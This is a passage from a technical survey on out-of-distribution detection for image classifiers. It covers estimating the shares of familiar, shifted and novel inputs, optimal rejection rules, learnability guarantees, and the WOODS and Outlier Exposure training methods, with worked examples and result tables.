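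If the engineers knew only that at most 60% of group 1 is ID, the same steps would give 0.42, which is closer to the truth than 0.5. Zhu and colleagues prove that any valid upper bound gives an answer between κ and κ_max. But a guess of 30%, which is below the true 43%, gives 0.21 and overstates the unfamiliar part.

For gamma-ray detectors, physicists can derive the acceptance function from a lower bound on the background radiation at certain energies. Zhu and colleagues report better estimates in their experiments than those from standard methods or regrouping. They also prove that the error shrinks at nearly the 1/√n rate if the acceptance function is correct and a suitable region exists after subsampling. When wild data contain ID, shifted and novel inputs, a correct acceptance function gives the true ID share, however mild the shift. Subtracting that share from 1 gives π_c + π_s exactly.

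### Several known classes

Sanderson and Scott's class proportion estimation, from 2014, treats each known class in turn as the known component, estimates its share of the wild data, and assigns the remainder to the novel class. It estimates the share from the ROC curve of a classifier trained to separate the two samples, which shows what fraction of each sample the classifier puts on one side of every threshold. The slope of the line from a point on the curve to the top right corner is again the ratio of wild to known images in a bin.

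A later version by Scott replaces each count with a cautious bound and returns the ratio of the bounds. Garg and colleagues compared it with the best-bin method, which uses its bound only to choose the threshold. On the CIFAR-10 task with five classes against five, the errors were 0.091 for Scott's version and 0.072 for the best bin. On the digits 1 and 7 they were 0.037 and 0.008. (These runs are separate from those in the table above.)

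Impure bins inflate the estimated share of each known class. If the estimates for ten known classes are each 0.03 too high, the novel share, calculated as one minus their sum, comes out 0.3 too low. The open set label shift method of Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton avoids using that sum.

Suppose the training images are half cars and half trucks, and the wild data consists of 42% sunny cars, 18% sunny trucks and 40% deer. A direct estimate uses the smallest ratio of wild share to training share, which is 0.18 / 0.5 = 0.36 for trucks, and puts the novel share at 64%. The method first works out that the wild data contains cars and trucks in the proportion 7 to 3, then resamples the training images to match. The ratios become 0.42 / 0.7 for cars and 0.18 / 0.3 for trucks. Both equal 0.6, which gives the correct novel share of 40%.

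Snowy vehicles may also distort the class balance, besides being counted as novel. Suppose the ID part is 60% of the wild data and contains as many cars as trucks, but the first step estimates 7 cars to 3 trucks because it mistakes snowy trucks for cars. After resampling, the lowest ratio, for cars, is 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43, so the method would underestimate even the sunny part, at 43% of the data instead of 60%.

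### Averaging over certified ID images

All the estimators so far search for a region that the unknown component avoids. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, instead assume that someone supplies images from such a region. They need the ID share, which they write as π_mix, because their rejection rule uses the ratio of novel to ID density and the wild sample gives only the ratio of wild to ID density. Their π_mix is 1 − π in the two-part notation and κ in this section.

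Their method trains a scoring function s to separate ID images from wild ones, with a loss that gives both samples equal weight. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, exp(−s(x)) equals p_wild(x) / p_in(x). This ratio is exactly κ for "strictly inlier" images, which the unknown component never produces (p_out(x) = 0), so the method estimates κ by averaging exp(−s(x)) over a set of them. Narasimhan and colleagues consider such a set easy to obtain, by picking out typical training images or taking a random subset of the training data. In their experiments, they used a random 5% of the ID test set, which they held back.

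Random ID images are not strictly inlier if the components overlap, and a short calculation gives the resulting error. Let S be the support of P_in, the region where training images can fall. Averaging over P_in multiplies the ratio by p_in(x), which cancels the denominator:

average of p_wild / p_in over P_in = P_wild(S) = κ + π_c P_covariate(S) + π_s P_semantic(S)

The estimator returns the ID share plus the mass from all other components in the region where training images can occur. In the two-part case, this extra mass is (1 − κ) P_out(S). If P_in gives every possible image some probability, however small, the estimator returns 1 whatever the true share is. A trained network will not reproduce the ratio exactly, so in practice the estimate may be higher or lower than these values.

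For the four groups, the ratio is 0.7 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2. Random ID images give the average, 0.6, while the best-bin estimator takes the minimum, 0.5. An average can't be lower than the minimum, so with exact ratios the random-image version overestimates the ID share by at least as much as the best-bin estimator does. It can also make a later density estimate negative, which is impossible. The method computes the density of the unknown part relative to the ID part as (p_wild / p_in − κ) / (1 − κ), and with κ = 0.6 this is (0.5 − 0.6) / 0.4 = −0.25 in group 2.

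Because the average is over exponentials, a few badly scored images can dominate it. If one ID image in a hundred gets s = −4, that image alone adds about 0.55 to the estimate.

Properly certified images would remove the bias in the two-part mixture. Under covariate shift, certifying that an image shows a known class is not enough, because the shifted component must also never produce such an image. In all three readings of the four-group example, a person could certify by looking at the images that groups 1 and 2 contain no animals, but the average over both groups is still 0.6. Under reading A, shifted vehicles also fall into group 1, so only group 2 qualifies, and it gives the correct 0.5. Under reading C, shifted vehicles fall into both groups, so no image qualifies.

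Narasimhan and colleagues measure how well the final system rejects inputs, not the accuracy of the estimated share. The two can differ because a wrong κ leaves the density ratio's ranking of the images unchanged.

### Treating the shifted images as the unknown component

Positive-unlabelled learning usually looks for a different class among the unlabelled data. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) instead look for known classes in a changed style. Their unlabelled pool contains ID and covariate-shifted images but no novel classes, and the task is to identify the shifted images. They don't estimate the share of shifted images, but their results are relevant here because estimators that rely on a classifier can only measure shifted data that the classifier can distinguish from ID data.

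The overlap between the two distributions limits how accurately any classifier can tell which one an image came from. If each supplies half the images, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between the distributions, which runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. If d is 0.2, even the best possible classifier mislabels 40% of the images.

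Their method, S-PUNA, describes each image by features from the middle of a vision transformer, a type of image network. It begins with 1,000 labelled ID images and a pool of unlabelled ones. The 30 pool images farthest from the ID images become the first provisional shifted set, and the 30 nearest join the ID set. Each round compares every remaining image's distance to both sets and adds the 1,500 clearest cases to each set. The method stops when the shifted set's spectral entropy falls, meaning that the set's variation has become less evenly spread across directions in feature space. A small network then learns to reproduce the provisional labels.

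The stopping rule partly substitutes for knowing the shifted share, because it determines how much of the pool is marked as shifted. Gabetni and colleagues argue that the entropy must fall as soon as ID images contaminate the shifted set. Their proof works when the features vary equally in all directions, but the claim does not hold in general. If the shifted images vary mostly in one direction and the ID images are offset from them in another, a little contamination makes the variation more even and raises the entropy.

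The main experiments used ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, as ID data. The shifted images came from four ImageNet variants: new photographs gathered by the original procedure (ImageNet-V2), drawings and other renditions (ImageNet-R), corrupted images (ImageNet-C), and AI-generated images. With 7,000 ID and 7,000 shifted images in the pool, S-PUNA reached an average AUROC of 98.20%, compared with 90.59% for Dist-PU, the best earlier positive-unlabelled method, and 98.61% for a classifier trained with full labels. On these benchmarks, labelling the shifted images added very little once the pool was available.

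Gabetni and colleagues also varied the share of shifted images in the pool. The table gives average AUROC in percent.

| Method | 5% shifted | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-PUNA | 91.61 | 95.75 | 98.20 | 95.53 |
| LaGAM | 85.08 | 87.45 | 89.75 | 90.92 |
| Dist-PU | 71.04 | 86.40 | 90.59 | 92.17 |
| saPU | 60.24 | 75.53 | 89.01 | 92.03 |

S-PUNA outperforms the other methods at every share of shifted images, but its own results are best at an even split. It seems designed for that split, since it adds the same number of images to both sides in each round. A pool of 14,000 with 5% shifted images contains only 700 of them, fewer than the 1,500 images that a single round adds at the default setting. This may explain part of the drop in performance, and it shows how a method can depend on the mixing weights without taking them as an input.

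Gabetni and colleagues tested whether a system can also do without the pool by running 14 out-of-distribution detectors that score images one at a time, using a network trained only on ID data. On ImageNet-V2, their AUROC was between 54% and 59%. A dozen anomaly detectors scored between 50% and 55%, and three diffusion-based methods scored about 62% to 63%. Stronger shifts were easier to detect, and the best detector reached 87% on ImageNet-R. Detecting mild shift therefore seems to require either labels or a pool containing many shifted images.

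The free energy score had an AUROC of 54.30% on ImageNet-V2, so it would reject these mildly shifted images only slightly more often than ID ones. That is useful in a system that should go on classifying snowy cars, but a score that cannot separate two groups cannot be used to estimate their shares, including π_c.

S-PUNA also adapts specifically to the shift in its pool. After training on corrupted images, it scored only 56.80% on AI-generated ones. It reached 82.83% in a test closer to the road scenes, which used normal driving images as ID data and images from bad weather and poor light as shifted data.

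None of these pools contained novel images, such as images of deer. Gabetni and colleagues observe that, in most layers of the network, images of new classes lie farther from ImageNet than shifted images do. In a pool with all three kinds of data, the 30 most distant images, which start the shifted set, would therefore probably be novel, and each later round would add the images closest to them.

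## How the weights enter rejection decisions and learning guarantees

A detector can rank images by novelty without an estimate of how many are novel, but rejecting images also requires a threshold. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and on the mixing weights, which are the proportions of familiar, shifted and novel inputs.

### The optimal rejection rule

A road-scene system has two good reasons to hand an image to a person. The image may show a deer, or it may show a distant vehicle that the classifier has a fair chance of getting wrong. Narasimhan and colleagues put both into one cost:

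cost = (1 − c_in − c_out) × P_in(accepted and misclassified) + c_in × P_in(rejected) + c_out × P_out(accepted)

Here c_in is the weight on rejecting ID images, c_out is the weight on accepting novel images, and the remaining weight is on misclassifying ID images.

The best decision follows from comparing two costs for each image x. Let m(x) be the probability of the most likely class if x is an ID image. Rejecting x adds c_in p_in(x) to the cost, and accepting it adds (1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − m(x)) p_in(x) + c_out p_out(x). Dividing both by p_in(x) gives the rule, which is to reject x if

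(1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − m(x)) + c_out p_out(x) / p_in(x) > c_in

and to reject every image that P_in never produces.

Suppose c_in = 0.2 and c_out = 0.1. A clear sunny truck with m = 0.95 and a density ratio p_out / p_in of 0.5 scores 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.085, so the system accepts it. A distant vehicle with m = 0.6 and the same ratio scores 0.33, so the system sends it to a person. A deer that the classifier labels a truck with m = 0.95 scores 0.635 if its density ratio is 6, so the system also sends it to a person.

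If c_out is 0, only the chance of misclassification matters, and the rule becomes a confidence threshold. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, only the density ratio matters. In general the rule needs both, because confidence carries no information about classes outside the list. Suppose one deployment image has a 45% chance of being a car, 45% of being a truck and 10% of being a deer, and another has chances of 5%, 5% and 90%. A classifier trained only on vehicles learns the relative chances of car and truck, so its confidence is 50% for both images.

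### Two places where the novel share enters

The cost above is built from rates within each component, so the rate for deer counts the same whether deer are common or rare. Engineers are more likely to know what a single mistake costs. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, start from costs per image, which makes the novel share π visible. Let a misclassification cost 1, rejecting an ID image e_1, accepting a novel image e_2, and correctly rejecting a novel image e_3. The optimal rule is then to reject x if

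(1 − m(x)) + (e_2 − e_3) × π / (1 − π) × p_out(x) / p_in(x) > e_1

Take an image with m close to 1 and a density ratio of 6, and let e_1 = 0.2 and e_2 − e_3 = 1. If 10% of inputs are novel, the score is 6/9, or 0.67, and the system should reject the image. If 1% are novel, the score is 6/99, or 0.06, and the system should accept the same image.

Narasimhan and colleagues also consider a budget, where the system may reject at most a fixed fraction of all inputs. The weights then depend on the ID share κ, with c_in = λκ and c_out = c_fn − λ(1 − κ), where λ is the multiplier on the budget constraint and c_fn is the penalty the user sets for accepting novel inputs. Their appendix swaps the two labels. They suggest using the ID share of the wild sample for κ, which is right only if deployment keeps the same mixture.

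The novel share enters a second time through the conversion from the wild-to-ID ratio to the one that the rule needs:

p_out / p_in = (p_wild / p_in − κ) / (1 − κ)

The table shows the results of three estimates of the ID share for an image that is 1.5 times as common in the wild data as in the training data. The last column is the density ratio times the novel odds, π / (1 − π), as the rule with costs per image requires.

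| ID share κ | Density ratio p_out / p_in | Novel odds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.5 | 0.250 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 0.111 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 11 | 0.053 | 0.58 |

The density ratio is very sensitive to κ when novel inputs are rare. An error of 0.01 in κ changes the ratio by about 0.1 when κ is 0.80 but by about 2 when κ is 0.95. Someone who sets c_in and c_out directly gets the full effect of that error.

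The product is much steadier, and it moves in the opposite direction. It simplifies to (p_wild / p_in) / κ − 1, the odds that this image is novel. The factor 1 − κ cancels only if the wild sample and the deployment data have the same novel share. If 20% of inputs were novel when the engineers collected the sample but only 5% are now, the correct product is 3.5 × 0.053 = 0.18 instead of 0.88, so with e_1 = 0.2 the system should accept the image rather than reject it.

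Covariate-shifted images also disturb the conversion, even if κ is exactly right. An image of a snowy car, for example, gets a high ratio because such images are common in the wild sample and almost absent from training.

### Experiments with 90% and 10% novel wild data

Narasimhan and colleagues tested the rule with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, as ID data. Half of the test images were novel. One version of the rule needs no wild data and uses the classifier's confidence and a ready-made novelty score, which is the size of the network's feature vector. Another learns the density ratio from a wild sample. They scored both versions by a joint risk, where lower is better. To compute it, they added 0.75 for each accepted novel image and 0.25 for each accepted but misclassified ID image, divided the total by the number of accepted images, and averaged the result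 over all rejection rates.

| Novel share of wild data | Method | House numbers | Places | Resized LSUN | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Confidence alone | 0.318 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.350 |
| 90% | Rule, ready-made score | 0.223 | 0.286 | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| 90% | Rule, learned ratio | 0.289 | 0.305 | 0.187 | 0.249 |
| 10% | Confidence alone | 0.313 | 0.287 | 0.300 | 0.402 |
| 10% | Rule, ready-made score | 0.196 | 0.210 | 0.223 | 0.318 |
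| 10% | Rule, learned ratio | 0.221 | 0.199 | 0.215 | 0.218 |

Places and LSUN are collections of scene photographs. The learned ratio does better with 10% novel data than with 90% on three of the four test sets, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of the share because the source of the novel data also differs. In the 90% runs shown here, the novel part of the wild sample consisted of random web images, unlike the test images. In the 10% runs, it came from the same collection as the test images. A good match between the novel inputs in the sample and those that arrive later may well matter more than the share. Small differences between the two experiments also mean little, because the result for confidence alone, which uses no wild data, moved from 0.392 to 0.300 on resized LSUN.

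Joint risk depends heavily on the novel share of the test set, so a value measured at one share does not predict the value at another. When Narasimhan and colleagues raised this share from 25% to 75%, keeping the wild data at 90% novel, the joint risk of using confidence alone on house numbers rose from 0.171 to 0.501. The joint risk of the best method on house numbers, a version of the rule with a different ready-made score, rose from 0.111 to 0.377. At both shares, some version of the rule had a lower joint risk than the older methods.

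The rule's performance also depends on how accurate its density ratio is. With ImageNet as ID data and no wild sample, the version based on feature size did worse than plain confidence on all eight test sets. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that when the ratio is inaccurate, their rule often performs worse than SIRC, an older heuristic that multiplies the two scores instead of adding them.

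### Fixing the share of ID images accepted

Engineers can remove the deployment share from the rule by changing what they ask for. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, require the system to accept at least a share t of ID images. Subject to that, it should minimise

(1 − α) × (error rate on accepted ID images) + α × (share of novel images accepted)

where α sets the relative importance of the two. The optimal score is

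1 − m(x) + α t / (1 − α) × p_out(x) / p_in(x)

and the threshold is the value that lets a share t of held-back ID images pass. Nothing here depends on how many novel inputs will arrive. If the requirement concerned the share of all inputs accepted, as in a rejection budget, π would come back, because that share is a weighted average of the ID and novel acceptance rates.

Franc and colleagues learn the density ratio from labelled ID data and a wild sample, so they need the novel share of that sample, which can differ from the share in deployment. In the conversion formula, subtracting κ shifts every score by the same amount, and changing the threshold can offset this. Dividing by 1 − κ, however, affects how much weight novelty gets relative to the chance of misclassification. If 10% of the sample is novel and the estimate is 5%, novelty gets twice the weight it should. Franc and colleagues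 estimate the share and the ratio in one fit, which requires irreducibility. They call that assumption practical and typically satisfied, which is optimistic because Zhu and colleagues list applications where it fails.

On ImageNet, with a wild sample that was half novel, the method's average cost over all acceptance rates was 4.2% to 7.4% on five novel collections. Confidence alone gave 9.4% to 17.5%, and the estimated density ratio alone gave 12.7% to 16.7%, so combining the two scores accounts for much of the gain. An ordinary classifier trained to separate the two samples, which treats the whole wild sample as novel, gave 5.2% to 8.8% when combined with confidence in the same way. The wild sample's novel images came from the same collections as the test images, which gave the method an advantage over confidence alone.

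### Why a good FPR95 does not make alarms useful

The value of a detector's alarms can depend on the deployment share even when its rejection rule doesn't. Suppose a detector rejects 5% of ID images and 90% of novel ones, so its FPR95 is 10%. Each rejection is an alarm that a person has to check. The table counts the alarms per 1,000 images for three mixtures. In the third mixture, the detector also rejects 40% of the covariate-shifted images.

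| Mixture | Novel images flagged | ID images flagged | Shifted images flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% ID, 10% novel | 90 | 45 | 0 | 67% |
| 99% ID, 1% novel | 9 | 49.5 | 0 | 15% |
| 60% ID, 30% shifted, 10% novel | 90 | 30 | 120 | 37.5% |

FPR95 is 10% in every row. With 1% novel inputs, more than five in six alarms are for sunny traffic. To bring the share of alarms that are deer back to 67%, the engineers would have to cut false alarms on ID images from 5% to about 0.45% and still catch 90% of the deer. FPR95 can't show whether the detector can do this, because it is measured at the threshold where 5% of ID images raise an alarm.

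In the last row, snowy vehicles cause half of all alarms. The detector flags 24% of the inputs there, a rate that would mislead engineers who assumed the data had only ID and novel inputs. They would solve 0.05 (1 − π) + 0.90 π = 0.24 and conclude that 22% of the inputs are novel.

When novel images are rarer, acceptances become more trustworthy and alarms less so. The share of accepted images that are ID rises from 98.8% in the first row to 99.9% in the second. In their 2023 paper, Franc and colleagues treat a minimum for this share as a separate kind of requirement, suited to cases where π is known, because it can't be checked without π. They also remark that more than half the images in common benchmark data sets are novel, which is unrealistically high, so they report measures that don't depend on π. Anyone planning how many people are needed to check the alarms still has to know π.

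Detection measures also leave out the classifier's own mistakes. On resized LSUN, Narasimhan and colleagues found that outlier exposure, which trains the network on the wild images as examples of outliers, had an FPR95 of 0.4%. Their rule with the learned ratio had 0.9%. Yet the rule had the lower joint risk, 0.187 against 0.204, because it also rejects ID images that the classifier would probably get wrong. (The wild sample was 50% novel for the first comparison and 90% for the second, so the figures do not describe exactly the same detectors.)

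### Learning guarantees when the share is unknown

Many detectors learn from ID data alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when such learning can come with a guarantee. They use the standard notion of *probably approximately correct* learning. A problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable performance for every case in a stated family. Each case consists of an ID distribution, a novel distribution and a novel share π.

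A family is a prior-unknown space if, whenever it contains two components mixed at one value of the share π, it also contains them mixed at every other value in [0, 1). Fang and colleagues argue that this is the realistic setting because ID data carries no information about π.

Whether the share π of novel inputs matters depends on the measure of success. Risk is the average loss over the mixture, (1 − π) times the ID risk plus π times the novel risk. The training data do not depend on π, so the algorithm has to return one classifier whose risk is close to the lowest achievable for every π. AUROC does not depend on π, so learnability under AUROC is the same for all shares.

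No detector can meet the requirement to handle every share when ID and novel data overlap. Suppose 20% of ID images and 50% of novel images show indistinct shapes in fog that no detector can tell apart, and all other images are easy. Accepting the foggy images gives a risk of 0.5π, while rejecting them gives a risk of 0.2(1 − π).

| Novel share π | Risk if it accepts foggy shapes | Risk if it rejects them |
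|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Accepting is better when π is below 2/7, and rejecting is better when it is above. An algorithm trained only on ID data cannot determine which case applies, however much of that data it has. Whatever it decides, its risk exceeds the best possible by at least 0.13 in one of the two rows.

Fang and colleagues turn this into a general condition. For a single pair of ID and novel distributions mixed in an unknown share, detection is learnable under risk exactly when, for every π, the lowest achievable risk equals the weighted average of the lowest ID risk and the lowest novel risk. This means one classifier must be able to do as well as possible on both parts at once. If we ignore errors in naming the vehicles, accepting everything brings the ID risk to zero and rejecting everything brings the novel risk to zero, so the weighted average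 is zero. When the two distributions overlap, no detector achieves zero risk on the mixture, so the condition fails.

AUROC does not depend on the share of novel inputs, but what those inputs look like is still unknown. If the novel images resemble distant trucks, a detector should rank distant trucks low, and if they resemble distant cars, it should rank distant cars low. The training data are identical in both cases. Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can succeed under AUROC for all distributions either, unless its detectors never rank two images in opposite orders. Franc and colleagues (2024) prove that their rejection problem, which does not contain π, also cannot be learned from ID data alone without assumptions about the distributions.

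Ruling out overlap does not guarantee that detection is learnable. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection over all non-overlapping pairs is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition only formally, since even a 32-by-32 colour image has 256^3072 possible values. The results are more encouraging when a minimum distance separates novel inputs from ID ones, but they don't establish when detection can work for novel inputs close to the known classes.

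In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) found that these results are pessimistic partly because of how they define learnability. Fang and colleagues require a single sample size that suffices for the whole family. Garov and Chaudhuri call this uniform learnability, and add a non-uniform version in which the algorithm may keep drawing ID data until it has enough.

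| Assumption | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| ID and novel regions do not overlap | no | no |
| A known minimum distance separates them | yes | if the ID region has bounded size |
| No overlap, and the ID or novel density changes only gradually | yes | if the ID region has bounded size |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex and has a density | yes | no |

In the second row, the algorithm can accept every input within the minimum distance of some training image. It then never accepts a novel input, and it covers more of the ID region as the sample grows. However, the guarantee covers only two kinds of data, and a snowy car too far from every sunny one gets rejected.

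The first row is a stronger negative result than the earlier one because it holds for detectors of any complexity. It also disproves a conjecture that Fang and colleagues made in 2022. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below π(1 − π) for all non-overlapping pairs. With 10% novel inputs, this bound is 0.09, compared with a risk of 0.10 for a detector that accepts everything.

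They also find that knowing π does not change what is learnable in the realizable case, where some detector makes no errors. Suppose an algorithm works for a known π and engineers want error rates of at most 5% on both ID and novel data. If they require an overall risk of at most 0.05 times the smaller of π and 1 − π, the resulting detector meets the 5% limit on both parts, so it works for any share. (The printed proof divides by the smaller share where it should multiply.) With π = 0.01, the risk target is 0.0005, so the conversion can need far more data.

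When the two kinds of data overlap, every detector makes errors, and the equivalence no longer holds. Some problems are then learnable only if π is known. In the fog example, an engineer who knew that 10% of inputs are novel, and that half of those are foggy shapes, would accept the foggy shapes and reach the lowest possible risk.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a batch of unlabelled deployment data could supply a reliable estimate of π. It could for a two-part mixture without overlap, because irreducibility then holds, but knowing π does not change what is learnable in that case. With overlap, π affects the rejection decision, but the batch identifies π only if irreducibility still holds.

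## Training a novelty detector on a two-part mixture of unknown weight

An engineer can train a novelty detector on a wild sample even when the sample is not enough to determine π, the share of its images that are novel. WOODS ("Wild OOD detection sans Supervision"), a 2022 method by Katz-Samuels and colleagues, trains a classifier and a novelty detector together from labelled ID images and unlabelled wild ones, and its objective does not include π. The value of π still affects how well the training works, and an engineer who doesn't know it cannot tell how many deer the finished detector lets through.

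### Replacing novel images with wild ones

Ideally, engineers would train the detector to mark as few novel images IN as possible, subject to two limits. The detector may mark at most a share α of ID images OUT, since otherwise it could mark every image OUT, and the classifier's loss on ID images may not exceed τ. Engineers cannot measure the share of novel images marked IN without a clean sample of novel images, so WOODS minimises the share of wild images marked IN under the same limits.

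Let r be the share of ID images that the detector rejects and v the share of novel images that it accepts. In the two-part mixture,

share of wild images accepted = (1 − π)(1 − r) + πv

Rejecting more ID images lowers this share, so the best detector rejects as many as allowed, which makes r = α. The first term is then fixed at (1 − π)(1 − α), and only πv can still change. For any π above zero, the detector with the smallest πv also has the smallest v.

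The table shows three made-up detectors with α = 0.05.

| Detector | ID rejected | Novel accepted | Wild accepted, π = 0.1 | Wild accepted, π = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| B | 5% | 60% | 91.5% | 94.3% |
| C | 2% | 20% | 90.2% | 96.4% |

Detector A has the lowest wild acceptance rate at both values of π. B and C swap ranks between the two values because they reject different fractions of ID images. The detectors can be compared without knowing π only when the limit binds.

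Blanchard and colleagues proved the equivalence in 2010 for detectors without a classifier. Their proof requires that some best detector rejects exactly a share α of ID images. An adjustable threshold normally guarantees this, because it can be moved to reject more images of both kinds until r reaches α. As a result, the objective would reward the detector for rejecting 5% of the sunny traffic even if the deer were trivially easy to recognise.

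The best detector, like the ranking of images by novelty, is the same for every novel share π that fits the data, so the argument doesn't require irreducibility. But the engineers can't work out v, the share of novel images the detector accepts, without knowing π. Suppose their detector accepts 87.5% of wild images and 95% of ID images. It then accepts about 1% of novel images if π is 0.08, 20% if π is 0.10 and 45% if π is 0.15. From the two observed rates, the engineers can conclude only that π is at least 1 − 0.875/0.95, or about 0.079, since a smaller share would make v negative.

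### The cost of a small novel share

Calculating the novel acceptance rate from the wild one requires dividing by π, which magnifies every error. If sampling error puts the wild rate off by 0.01, the novel rate is off by 0.1 when π = 0.1 and by 0.5 when π = 0.02. Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same form for WOODS. The detector's error on novel images exceeds the best achievable by at most a constant times (ε_in + ε_wild)/π, where ε_in and ε_wild are the sampling errors of the ID and wild samples. These errors typically shrink as one over the square root of the sample size, so if π falls to a fifth of its value, the same guarantee needs 25 times as many images.

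A detector that slightly exceeds the limit on r can also look good on wild data while missing most of the novelties. At π = 0.02, rejecting one percentage point more of the ID images lowers the wild acceptance rate as much as rejecting 49 points more of the deer.

The guarantee shows how the difficulty grows, but it does not predict how a particular network will perform. Its ε terms include a measure of how well the network can fit random labels, and large networks can fit them perfectly, in which case the bound is uninformative. Katz-Samuels and colleagues argue that their training restrains the network by penalising large weights, using one network for both tasks, and starting from a trained classifier with a small learning rate.

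When π = 0, the unlabelled data contains no novelties for the method to learn from. Katz-Samuels and colleagues leave this case out as straightforward for that reason. But a sample collected before the first deer arrives has π = 0, and the engineers may not know it. Training then tries to separate two samples from the same distribution, and Blanchard and colleagues point out that the best possible result is random guessing. They suggest adding a small share of artificial points, spread evenly over the input space, to the unlabelled data. If there are no real novelties, the detector learns to reject regions where ID data is sparse. If there are many, the artificial points have little effect. For photographs, evenly spread points would look like television static, so a network would probably learn little about deer from them.

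### From the objective to a training loop

Gradient-based training cannot minimise a count of accepted images directly, because a small change in the network usually leaves the count unchanged. WOODS marks an image OUT when its free energy E(x) is positive, and replaces the count with smooth sigmoid losses:

- loss on a wild image: 1 / (1 + exp(wE(x)))
- loss on an ID image: 1 / (1 + exp(−wE(x)))

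Here w is a learned steepness, taken as positive. (The paper prints both formulas with the opposite sign, which gives the same losses if the learned w is negative.) With w = 1, an image with an energy of −4 has a loss of 0.98 if it comes from the wild sample and 0.02 if it comes from the ID sample. Sunny scenes in the wild sample therefore push the energy of sunny scenes up, while the limit on ID loss holds it down. Deer have no counterpart among the labelled images, so nothing holds their energy down. Snowy cars have no exact counterpart either, which causes a problem when the wild data contains covariate shift.

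The sigmoid is used because its two losses for any energy add up to 1, as the acceptance and rejection rates do. The equation for the wild acceptance rate therefore still holds with average losses in place of r and v. The limit α applies to an average loss instead of a count. A rejected ID image has a loss of at least 0.5, so a limit of 0.05 allows the detector to reject up to 10% of ID images.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues also tested a variant, WOODS-alt, which attaches a small separate network to the classifier's features and uses its output g as the novelty score. The loss is max(1 − g, 0) for wild images and max(1 + g, 0) for ID images. The two losses sum to a constant only when g is between −1 and 1, so the argument for ignoring π doesn't carry over exactly.

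A simpler design would drop the limit on r and add a fixed penalty c × r to the wild acceptance rate. The total is then

(1 − π) + πv + (c − 1 + π)r

With c = 1, errors on the two components count equally whatever π is. For any other c, their relative weight depends on π. If c = 2, rejecting ID images counts 3 times as much as accepting novel ones when π = 0.5, and 51 times as much when π = 0.02. If c = 0.5 and π = 0.1, the last term is negative and training rewards rejecting ID images. Setting a limit on r instead specifies the desired result directly, and the algorithm has to find the weight that produces it.

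Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue generally in *Position* for using limits instead of fixed penalties. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed penalty weights brought the average to the target, but a method that adjusts the weight during training succeeded with 15 of 20 step sizes.

WOODS adjusts the weights with the augmented Lagrangian method. Let u be the amount by which a loss exceeds its limit. Each limit then adds a penalty ψ(u) to the wild loss:

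ψ(u) = λu + βu²/2 if βu + λ ≥ 0, and −λ²/(2β) otherwise

The multiplier λ and the penalty strength β are separate for each limit. With λ = 0.5 and β = 2, an excess of 0.04 pushes on the network with a weight of λ + βu = 0.58. If the loss is far enough below its limit, the penalty is flat and no longer affects training. The loop works as follows:

1. Start from a network that already classifies ID images.
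2. Draw 128 labelled and 128 wild images, add up the average wild loss and the two penalties, and adjust the network to reduce the total. Repeat for one pass through the data.
3. After the pass, raise λ for a limit that the network exceeds and lower it for a limit that it meets.
4. If a loss is more than 0.05 above its limit, multiply that limit's β by 1.1 or 1.5.
5. Return to step 2.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues set α to 0.05 and τ to twice the loss of the starting classifier. The tolerance in step 4 is as large as α, so training can settle at twice the intended ID loss without β increasing. FPR95 would not reveal this, because its threshold is chosen separately during evaluation. Ramirez and colleagues also warn that such loops can oscillate, that small batches give noisy estimates of the excess, and that a network can meet a limit on its training data but exceed it on new data.

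### Outlier Exposure with contaminated outliers

The main competing method in these experiments was Outlier Exposure. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained a classifier on its usual task while penalising it for confident predictions on a separate collection of outliers. The penalty is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. For their CIFAR experiments, they took the outliers from 80 million small web images, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR. With these outliers, average AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 73.1% to 87.9%.

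Applied to wild data, Outlier Exposure treats every image as novel, including the familiar ones. Suppose there are 100 classes, 10% of the wild data is novel, and the outlier penalty has a weight of 0.5, the value that Hendrycks and colleagues used for images. For an unmistakable sunny truck, the labelled sample pushes the network towards "truck" with weight 1, while the wild sample pushes it towards a uniform prediction with weight 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The combined loss is lowest at a confidence of about 69%, compared with 100% if the outlier set contained only novel images. For a deer that resembles nothing in the ID data, the best confidence is still 1%, so contamination narrows the gap between the truck and the deer but doesn't close it. During training, though, the network should recognise nine tenths of the images in the outlier penalty.

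### Results on CIFAR-100

Katz-Samuels and colleagues gave all the wild-data methods the same mixtures. They used half of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images as labelled ID data and the other half for the familiar part of the wild data. In the main experiment π was 0.1, and the novel images used in training came from the same collection as the novel test images. The table shows percentages averaged over five such collections.

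| Method | Uses wild data | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | no | 79.94 | 75.55 | 75.96 |
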